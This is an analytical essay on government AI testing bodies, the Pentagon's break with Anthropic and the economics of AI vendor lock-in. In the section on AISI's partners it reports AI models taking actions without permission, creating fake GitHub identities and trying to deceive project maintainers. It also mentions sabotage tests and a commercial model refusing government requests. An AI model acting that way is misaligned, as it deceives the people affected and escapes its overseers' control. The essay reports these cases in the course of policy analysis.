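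Like the factories in Gujarat, a developer can still choose who inspects it. If AISI became too troublesome, a company could give early access only to friendlier testers. Gujarat's auditors feared losing a fee, and nobody has measured whether the fear of losing a model to study has a similar effect on AISI. The effect could be weaker, since AISI would still exist without any one company's models. It could also be quite strong among scientists who took a pay cut to work on those models.

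We also can't tell from the experiment which part of the new system did the most good, because the researchers changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking together. Government testers are already paid independently, but usually nobody repeats their work. If the checks caused much of the improvement in Gujarat, AISI's public funding would be less reassuring than it appears. Two honest teams may also disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas a technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and compare the number with a legal limit.

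### Boeing and the American aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had legal power over Boeing and still came to rely on it too much. For years the agency had let selected Boeing employees carry out, on its behalf, parts of the safety certification of Boeing's own aircraft, including the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

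In 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and found the result "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

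The FAA case comes much closer to proof of capture than anything known about AISI or CAISI. The public interest in a safe aircraft was clear, and investigators with legal powers could read internal messages and learn who knew what. The AI partnerships also involve less delegation, because AISI's own employees run its tests. But neither body can keep an unsafe product off the market, as the FAA can.

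### What AISI has published about its partners

AISI's report on the July incident named both companies whose models had acted without permission. AISI probably would not have published such harsh findings if a partnership had badly distorted its judgement. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had tried to deceive the people who maintained real projects there. The report embarrassed AISI as well as its partners, because AISI had loosened the restrictions on the models.

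AISI also published unflattering results from its sabotage tests on Mythos Preview and its attack simulations with GPT-6 Astra. The Astra findings came out in September, the same month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models, and further findings on Mythos 5 followed in October. If AISI feared losing access, that didn't stop it from publishing these findings.

There is less evidence about smaller distortions. A company might have persuaded AISI to soften a sentence, drop a comparison or delay publication by two weeks, and nobody outside would know. AISI may also have findings that it hasn't published. The July incident was hard to hide because it affected outsiders and GitHub confirmed that the activity had broken its rules. AISI faced no such outside pressure over the Mythos Preview sabotage tests, so they are better evidence of its willingness to publish bad news.

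Irving's public criticism of the companies' security is a little more evidence that people who have worked on both sides can remain critical, though he made it after leaving AISI.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is no public evidence that a developer has captured AISI. AISI's published criticism makes severe capture unlikely, but weak capture is possible. Companies could influence AISI through access, information and jobs, though nobody has yet shown that a finding changed because a company did so.

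### When politicians control the testers

Outsiders have much less evidence for judging CAISI, and the more immediate threat to its independence comes from the White House. In June 2026 the White House ordered CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (The Standing, 2026) names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the order. It describes the halt as a step towards a classified system run by national security agencies.

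By then the White House was already helping to run the centre. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to help manage it. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

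The informal reporting to the White House that ABC News described in November may be the same change at a different stage. The story relied on two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly who now approves CAISSI's work.

Some political control over a government laboratory is normal and desirable, because voters can remove the president who oversees CAISI's scientists but not the scientists themselves. A warning about a dangerous model is also more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the White House can do more than a small office in the Commerce Department. Political control becomes a problem when the people who decide how to respond to a test also decide what the test found. A president may reasonably allow the release of a model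 that testers found dangerous, but should not be able to have that finding removed from the report.

Politicians could also make the centre's findings harsher. The administration has been in a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a group suing the government, the Commerce Department gave the company ninety minutes to comply with the June export order. An administration could use an alarming test result to punish a company, or keep a bad result secret to please one. Either would damage the centre's credibility, but only the second would fit the usual idea of an industry capturing its overseer.

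The halt in publication doesn't look like a simple case of industry capture either. It spared American developers some public criticism, but the reports don't say that any developer asked for it. ABC News notes that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and Senator Budd argued that publication would help American developers. The administration's stated concern with national security is a plausible reason for the halt, at least for results that would help attackers.

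One of the better ways to find out whether politics had affected CAISI's results would be to compare them with AISI's. The two bodies have tested some of the same models, and if CAISI regularly found American models safer than AISI did, people could ask why. But both bodies would have to publish their results, and CAISI has not published comparable ones for the leading American models. This doesn't show that anyone has altered CAISI's findings, but it leaves the centre with no way to rule that out.

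### The unpublished testing framework

The administration has also kept secret its framework for reviewing new models before release. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went to the White House to discuss it. Forlini (2026) reports that only a select group of companies that could choose to take part would know the details.

Most of what is known comes from leaks. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it didn't clearly define either condition. Companies should submit a model for the 30-day review when it is nearly ready to launch. While officials from several agencies review the model, it stays in a secure environment that records who uses it, and even the company's employees may have limited access.

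Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and people disagree about who gains from this. Their developers avoid a review that could delay a release by a month, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The Next Web reports that the administration largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, and that critics think the secrecy strengthens the biggest companies. The critics' view is close to Stigler's theory, in which established firms benefit from rules that are harder for newcomers to satisfy.

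The known facts don't prove that the large companies wrote the rules for their own benefit. Limiting a developer's use of its own model for a month hurts the developer, and it is hard to see why a company would ask for that. Nobody has reported that the companies asked for secrecy either. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the arrangement was becoming a "de facto licensing regime" and might burden companies more than President Biden's policies had. If he is right, the framework may constrain the companies more than they shaped it.

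Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a testing system secret. If the government published its exact hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried officials most. But Protect Democracy points out that the president's June order allows officials to classify only the method for deciding which models the framework covers. It argues that the rest appears to be unclassified, since the government has already shared it with private companies. Secrecy also can't stop developers from adapting to rules they have already seen.

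The group used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request government records, to ask for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the companies taking part. After about three weeks it had received no documents, and it sued on 1 September. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents. The refusal letter came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads and which had also made the September request about AISI.

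## How does a government come to depend on one AI supplier, and what does leaving cost?

Governments also depend on AI developers for the products they buy. A department that uses AI to sort letters or analyse intelligence may keep the same model for years because switching takes time and money, even if it is free to buy another. The best-documented case is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In February 2026 the president and the defence secretary ordered the military to stop using Claude, and the military needed about seven months to do it.

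### How competition turns into dependence

The economist Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) how a buyer can start with many possible suppliers and end up with one. Several firms may compete for the first contract on nearly equal terms. Once the winner starts work, both sides spend money on things that are useful only in this relationship. The supplier learns how the buyer works, and the buyer fits its systems and staff to the product. When the contract comes up for renewal, the losing firms can no longer compete equally, because the buyer would have to spend much of that money again to switch to one of them. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

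He had earlier studied a cable television franchise in Oakland, California. The winning bidder had promised a very low price, but then ran into delays and higher costs and asked for easier terms. The city largely gave in, because starting again with another company looked worse.

A supplier in this position can raise its price until the buyer would save money by leaving. It can also take advantage less visibly, by improving the product slowly, answering complaints late, or insisting on terms the buyer dislikes. A company that expects to have this power later has a reason to make the first contract cheap. Economists who study switching costs call this pattern "bargains then rip-offs". In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for a nominal $1, and OpenAI made a similar offer. This doesn't prove that either company planned to overcharge later, since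 companies also give discounts to find out what a new kind of customer needs.

### What ties a department to a model

Security approval can take longer than any other step. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it top-secret clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In June 2025 the company also obtained the highest cloud security certification for unclassified government data. A rival without the required clearances can't start work on a classified network.

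Engineers then connect the model to other software. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude went through other companies' products, including the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by the software company Palantir. Defence contractors also sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had used Claude to build. A department may therefore have to find out where a model is used before removing it. When federal agencies had to drop Claude in March 2026, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

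Staff also write prompts, the instructions that tell a model how to do a task, and adjust them until the answers are good enough. The same prompt may work less well with another model, which might format its answer differently or refuse a task the old model did.

A department that changes AI supplier has to test the new model. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies check its security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with earlier results and with people's answers. A model from another company would need the same checks. Upgrades need them too, because developers can't patch a model as they would ordinary software and instead train a new one. A department that upgrades regularly therefore already pays part of the cost of switching, and an upgrade is probably the cheapest time to change supplier.

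The cost of replacing staff habits is harder to estimate. People learn what a model does well and which of its answers they need to check. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official said they refused to look at any work their team had not run through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn, "because it's a different skill". Some of that skill carries over to another model, but some is knowledge of one model's quirks.

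### A worked example

Suppose a ministry uses one company's model in 40 workflows, such as checking grant applications and summarising case files. Rebuilding each workflow for another model would cost £50,000, including new connections, prompts, tests and training. Leaving would therefore cost £2 million.

A rival now offers an equally good model at the price the ministry already pays, and the ministry plans three years ahead. If the current supplier raises its price by £500,000 a year, staying costs an extra £1.5 million over three years. This is less than the £2 million cost of leaving, so the ministry grumbles and pays. If the supplier asks for £700,000 a year, staying costs an extra £2.1 million, and the ministry should leave. The break-even point is £2 million ÷ 3, or about £667,000 a year. In general:

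largest yearly overcharge = switching cost ÷ years over which the buyer counts the savings

If the ministry halves the cost of rebuilding a workflow to £25,000, leaving costs £1 million and the supplier can overcharge by only about £333,000 a year. The ministry can benefit from this lower limit even if it never leaves. If rebuilding a workflow still costs £50,000 and the move would also disrupt work worth £1 million, leaving costs £3 million and the limit rises to £1 million a year.

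Short budget periods make the problem worse. A ministry that looks only at this year's spending would accept an overcharge of almost £2 million before leaving its supplier, because it ignores the savings in later years.

These figures are upper limits. A real supplier would probably charge less, because it doesn't know exactly what leaving would cost the ministry, and because other departments might hear that it exploits its customers. The rival could also offer to pay for some of the rebuilding to win the contract. The ministry would then have to be careful with the new supplier, which would be just as hard to leave in three years.

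### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

In 2024, the military began using Claude in connection with its operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025, it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements with the same $200 million maximum as Anthropic's, so the Pentagon nominally had four suppliers.

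The Pentagon still came to depend on one supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that it had been "solely reliant on one model". He said this would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because any model can fall behind its competitors. In February, however, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Both statements can be true, because several companies wanted to sell to the Pentagon but their models weren't yet doing Claude's work on the classified networks. This is an example of Williamson's transformation, in which a buyer who had many bidders before the contract has only one working supplier afterwards.

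### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026, the terms allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, using weapons that kill without human control). These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or block a prohibited use, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

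In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

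Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position to Michael in a long email exchange. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that no one foresaw when existing laws were written, so a search could be lawful and still collect more about Americans than anyone had intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

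Michael later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. The offer allowed some flexibility, but it understandably alarmed the military, because an officer dealing with an incoming attack may not have time to call.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first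 implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

In this dispute the buyer, the Pentagon, asked for new terms, whereas in Williamson's usual story the supplier demands better terms once the buyer is dependent. Anthropic had prohibited the two uses all along, and the military had built its systems around Claude anyway. If the Pentagon had insisted on all lawful uses in 2024, it would have been much freer to decide whether to accept Anthropic's refusal.

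### From a refusal to a government-wide ban

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

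Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later appeals court opinion, dates this order to 6 March and reports that it called for removal "as soon as practical".

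The long phase-out suggests that the Pentagon had become very dependent on Claude. In a court filing quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic's lawyers used the phase-out to argue that Hegseth had claimed an urgent danger while ordering that Claude stay in use. The Pentagon could reply that switching Claude off overnight would have been more dangerous, but that would mean Claude was very hard to replace.

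Most civilian agencies could act faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An office that mainly uses a chatbot for drafting and research can turn it off without stopping its work.

The ban, which followed a dispute over a military contract, also interrupted Anthropic's work with an agency that was helping to make its models safer. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear weapons classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. The district court's order does not identify the projects, so the classifier may not have been among them.

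### Moving off Claude

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, suspended the bans while the case continued, but she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. A second designation, under a different law, stayed in force, and the Pentagon kept moving its work to other models.

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). TechNews says this is earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, although 180 days from 5 March is also 1 September.

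On 10 September, Michael said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". According to the Korean news site iNews24, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was 34 days after the original deadline, though iNews24 puts the delay at about two months.

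The BBC story, as iNews24 summarises it, seems to conflict with Michael's account of Maven. The summary attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems and names Maven as one place the military had used Claude. Michael had said that Maven's move was finished long before. Both accounts could be true if other systems caused the delay, but the summary doesn't date Maven's move. Michael had inside knowledge of the programme, but he also had a reason to present the move as quick and successful.

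It is also hard to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But an anonymous official said that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which couldn't run agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

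Michael didn't give a price for the move, so time is the best available measure of its difficulty. Seven months is fairly quick for a change across many classified systems. The Pentagon had a large budget, orders from the president, and three rich companies eager for the work. A small ministry would have fewer systems to change, but it would probably lack most of these advantages.

Some of the cost fell on other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that members had lost contracts and had their "workflows thrown into disarray". Some had to re-engineer the products they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was not involved in the dispute about weapons. The government may eventually pay for some of this through higher prices.

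### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to bring two cases. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
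|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, taking data, or otherwise manipulating the technology |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
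| Result | Court blocks this designation and the wider bans | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems |

#### The August ruling

The government based its case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company couldn't do this. A copy of Claude on a military system doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it to alter it or shut it down.

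The government then changed its argument, saying that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version of the model. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, and Michael's memo had linked that distrust to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

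Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government had also denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting, and the record didn't show that it had considered any milder measure. One of Michael's emails damaged his case. On 2 March he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security, but on 4 March, the day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

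The government won some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that several agencies, including the Commerce Department and NASA, had taken no final action. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her final order permanently blocks the bans but leaves that choice to the Pentagon.

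#### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit had sided with the Pentagon earlier, in April, when it refused to suspend the 2018 designation while it considered the case, though it acknowledged that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions". According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial loss to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict.

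In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled that the designation was lawful. Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law concerned people with bad intentions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority disagreed, reasoning that to "manipulate" a product can mean just to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use can mean just to decline permission. A company can therefore be a risk because of what it does, whatever its reasons. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), it took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

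Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to guard against deliberate and deceptive subversion. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. Software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products, and they can't be sure which limits the Pentagon will tolerate.

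#### Can both rulings be right?

The rulings are partly compatible because the laws differ. A judge could reasonably decide that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the 2010 law and still find that it was "any person" whose restrictions might deny the Pentagon the use of a product. But the two courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and the difference in wording does little to explain that disagreement.

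They also worried about different technical problems. The evidence before Lin makes it very unlikely that Anthropic could switch off a copy of Claude during a battle, but it doesn't rule out that Claude might refuse a task because of its training. Something similar happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests bad faith. The Pentagon can test for such refusals before it approves a model, but no tests cover everything that might happen in a war.

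Claude therefore remained excluded from the Pentagon's systems in autumn 2026, but Lin's order protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is a thin basis for a forecast, but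 it shows that the full court sometimes overturns its panels. In the other case, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both sides had asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Should a supplier be able to limit military uses?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who uses AI badly but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that supplies a general-purpose model can also affect far more military decisions than one that supplies a radio. If several suppliers each forbade different uses, a commander might need a lawyer to work out which model was allowed for which task. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

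Anthropic could answer that it was declining to sell something, which is different from giving orders. It also knew its product better than the customer did. An army doesn't usually accuse an engineer of setting military policy for saying that a bridge can't carry a tank. This defence works fairly well for autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's objection was largely that Claude would make mistakes. It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic mainly thought that the law allowed too much. In a democracy, that is a question for Congress. A company may still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should then expect to lose the contract.

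Losing the contract would have been ordinary for Anthropic. At the appeals hearing in May, its lawyer said the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon instead invoked a rarely used law rather than winding down the relationship through normal procurement, according to the law blog Notice & Comment.

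The Pentagon had a reasonable case for doing a little more than ending its direct purchases from Anthropic, because Claude would still have been inside the products of Palantir and other contractors, with the same restrictions. An order to keep Claude out of military systems deals with that problem. Hegseth's ban on unrelated business would have gone further, stopping a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its payroll department. That use has no effect on what soldiers can do with AI, so the main purpose of such a rule is to hurt the supplier.

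Punishing a refusal can also leave the government worse informed. In its petition, Anthropic warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Safety research depends on developers telling officials what their models can't do reliably. A company that has watched a competitor lose customers over such a warning may be slower to give one. There is no public evidence yet that any developer has kept quiet for this reason.

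### What the supplier had to lose

Anthropic depended on the government too. It had spent a year and a half on its security clearance and had built special models for national security customers, and much of that work was worth little to anyone else. Williamson's theory applies to suppliers as well, since a company that has invested in serving one customer has something to lose if that customer leaves.

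The direct contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. These are a litigant's own estimates, though Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them. They suggest that the government has more power over an AI supplier through its influence on other customers than through its own purchases.

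The government's lawyers replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its executives were still speaking freely. Lin thought this was because her injunction had held off most of the harm. Whatever the exact loss, the company did not give way in February when threatened with it.

The government did not manage a complete break either. In April 2026, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model. According to news reports from around that time, cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then about six weeks into its 180-day effort to remove Anthropic's products.

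## Does buying from several vendors solve the problem?

After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to avoid depending on a single company's model again. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, which until then had offered only Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Economists call this approach second sourcing and have studied it for decades, mostly in weapons purchases. Many are less confident than the official that it works.

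### What a buyer gains from a second supplier

A second supplier can hold down the price. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government that buys a new weapon in two stages. The company that developed the weapon makes the first batch, and then a second company bids against it for the rest. Only the developer knows what the weapon costs to make, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The developer tells the truth under the contracts that cost the government least. Under those contracts, if the developer's costs are high, the government switches to an existing alternative, even though the alternative costs still more. The government therefore has to be willing to switch even when that is more expensive, and a ministry that would never do so gains little from a second contract.

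A buyer can also put pressure on prices without a formal competition. According to IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, if one weapon becomes too expensive, the armed forces may shift some of their budget to something similar. A department that already uses two AI models could do the same by moving some work from one to the other.

Having a second supplier also means that if one company goes bankrupt, suffers a long outage or quarrels with the government, the other can take over some of its work.

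Finally, a buyer with two suppliers can compare them. If one model summarises asylum files badly, the files may be hard to summarise, but that explanation fails if a second model summarises the same files well. *An Incentive Effect of Multiple Sourcing* notes, citing 1982 work by Holmstrom, that such comparisons can improve contracts when the same shocks affect all the suppliers.

These benefits conflict. Suppliers that face the same difficulties are easy to compare, but they are poor insurance because they tend to fail together. They may also be cheaper. *Competition and Diversification Effects in Supply Chains with Supplier Default Risk* models a shop that buys from two suppliers, either of which might default before delivering. If the two are unlikely to default together, the shop has a good reason to order from both, so they compete less and charge more. The shop therefore prefers suppliers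 that fail at the same time. A hospital shouldn't make the same choice, because its shortages can harm patients, while a shop that runs out of stock mainly loses sales. The model suggests that a buyer with more than two suppliers may be able to get both low prices and protection.

### What the second supplier costs

*The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* (Harrison, 2012) uses a hypothetical weapon to show how these costs arise. Development costs $2,000 and the first unit costs $1,000. Each time the number of units made doubles, the cost per unit falls by 15% because the workers get better at making them. The government wants 100 units. Buying them all from one company costs $46,372 if the company makes no profit and $50,809 if it makes a 10% profit.

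If two companies each develop the weapon and make 50 units, the government pays about $56,200 by the same formula, even if neither company makes a profit. It pays for development twice, and neither company makes enough units to become as efficient as a single supplier would. Competition that eliminated the 10% profit would save about $4,400, but splitting the order adds about $9,800.

Other splits give different results, and Harrison found that some lead companies to bid higher. If the loser still gets a large share of the order, companies have less reason to bid low.

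Some evidence supports using a second supplier. Harrison cites an estimate that a second engine maker for the Joint Strike Fighter, an American warplane, would cut procurement costs by 11% to 18%. The estimate was based on two earlier engines. Harrison objects that nobody knows what those engines would have cost with only one maker, so nobody knows how much the second maker saved.

Theorists disagree too. Riordan and Sappington (1989) found in *Second Sourcing* that a second source is often of limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single one. With a second source, a company may expect to lose later orders to a rival, which gives it less reason to spend heavily on a better product. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* is more favourable and found that splitting orders sometimes lowers the expected cost when the government buys repeatedly and companies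 must spend money to enter the market. But two companies that regularly share the work may learn to keep prices high. According to theory cited in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, the incentive to collude is strong unless the bidders are unsure of each other's costs.

Most of these costs are smaller for AI than for weapons. The government is often the only customer for a weapon, so it pays for every design. AI developers sell the same models to millions of people and would build them without any government contracts. The arithmetic in Harrison's example therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary commercial chatbot.

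Splitting work among several vendors is more likely to discourage them from building special versions of their models for classified networks, because those versions have few other customers. Anthropic's top-secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, and a company that expects to win only a third of the classified work may decide that so much preparation isn't worthwhile.

For ordinary office work, the main cost is duplicate testing and setup. The ministry in the earlier example had 40 workflows, each costing £50,000 to rebuild for another model. Preparing the ten most important ones for a second vendor in advance would cost £500,000, plus £100,000 a year to keep them tested and up to date. Leaving the main supplier would then cost £1.5 million instead of £2 million. Over three years, the most the supplier could overcharge would fall by £500,000, the same amount as the initial preparation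 cost.

At best, then, lower prices cover the cost of preparation but not the £100,000 a year for upkeep, which works like an insurance premium. If the main supplier has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in any year, the premium is worth paying when losing those ten services would cost the ministry more than £2 million (£100,000 ÷ 0.05). A tax office or a hospital could easily lose that much. A team that uses AI to tidy up its minutes should probably buy one product, because losing the supplier could not cost it that much.

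Outsiders can't judge very well how likely an AI company is to become unavailable, because the company knows more than they do about its finances, its plans to retire old models, and the uses it might refuse to allow. *Supply Disruptions, Asymmetric Information, and a Dual Sourcing Option* models a manufacturer that knows less than its two suppliers do about their reliability. Buying from both costs this manufacturer more than it would cost one that knows the risks, because each supplier has a reason to misrepresent its reliability. The option of using both can still be worth more to the less informed manufacturer, provided that the cost of replacing a lost delivery is moderate.

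### Several models in one portal

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Gemini in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon be added. ChatGPT and Grok took more than eight months to arrive, and the dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out, so the platform offered only Gemini for most of its first year.

All three models now have approval for sensitive unclassified data, so staff can move a simple task from one to another. Other tasks may be harder to move. Vincent reports that staff can use ChatGPT to build tools for repeated work, such as filling in travel forms. A team that builds fifty of these tools would have to rebuild them to switch to Gemini. Each team could therefore come to depend on one vendor, even though the department has three.

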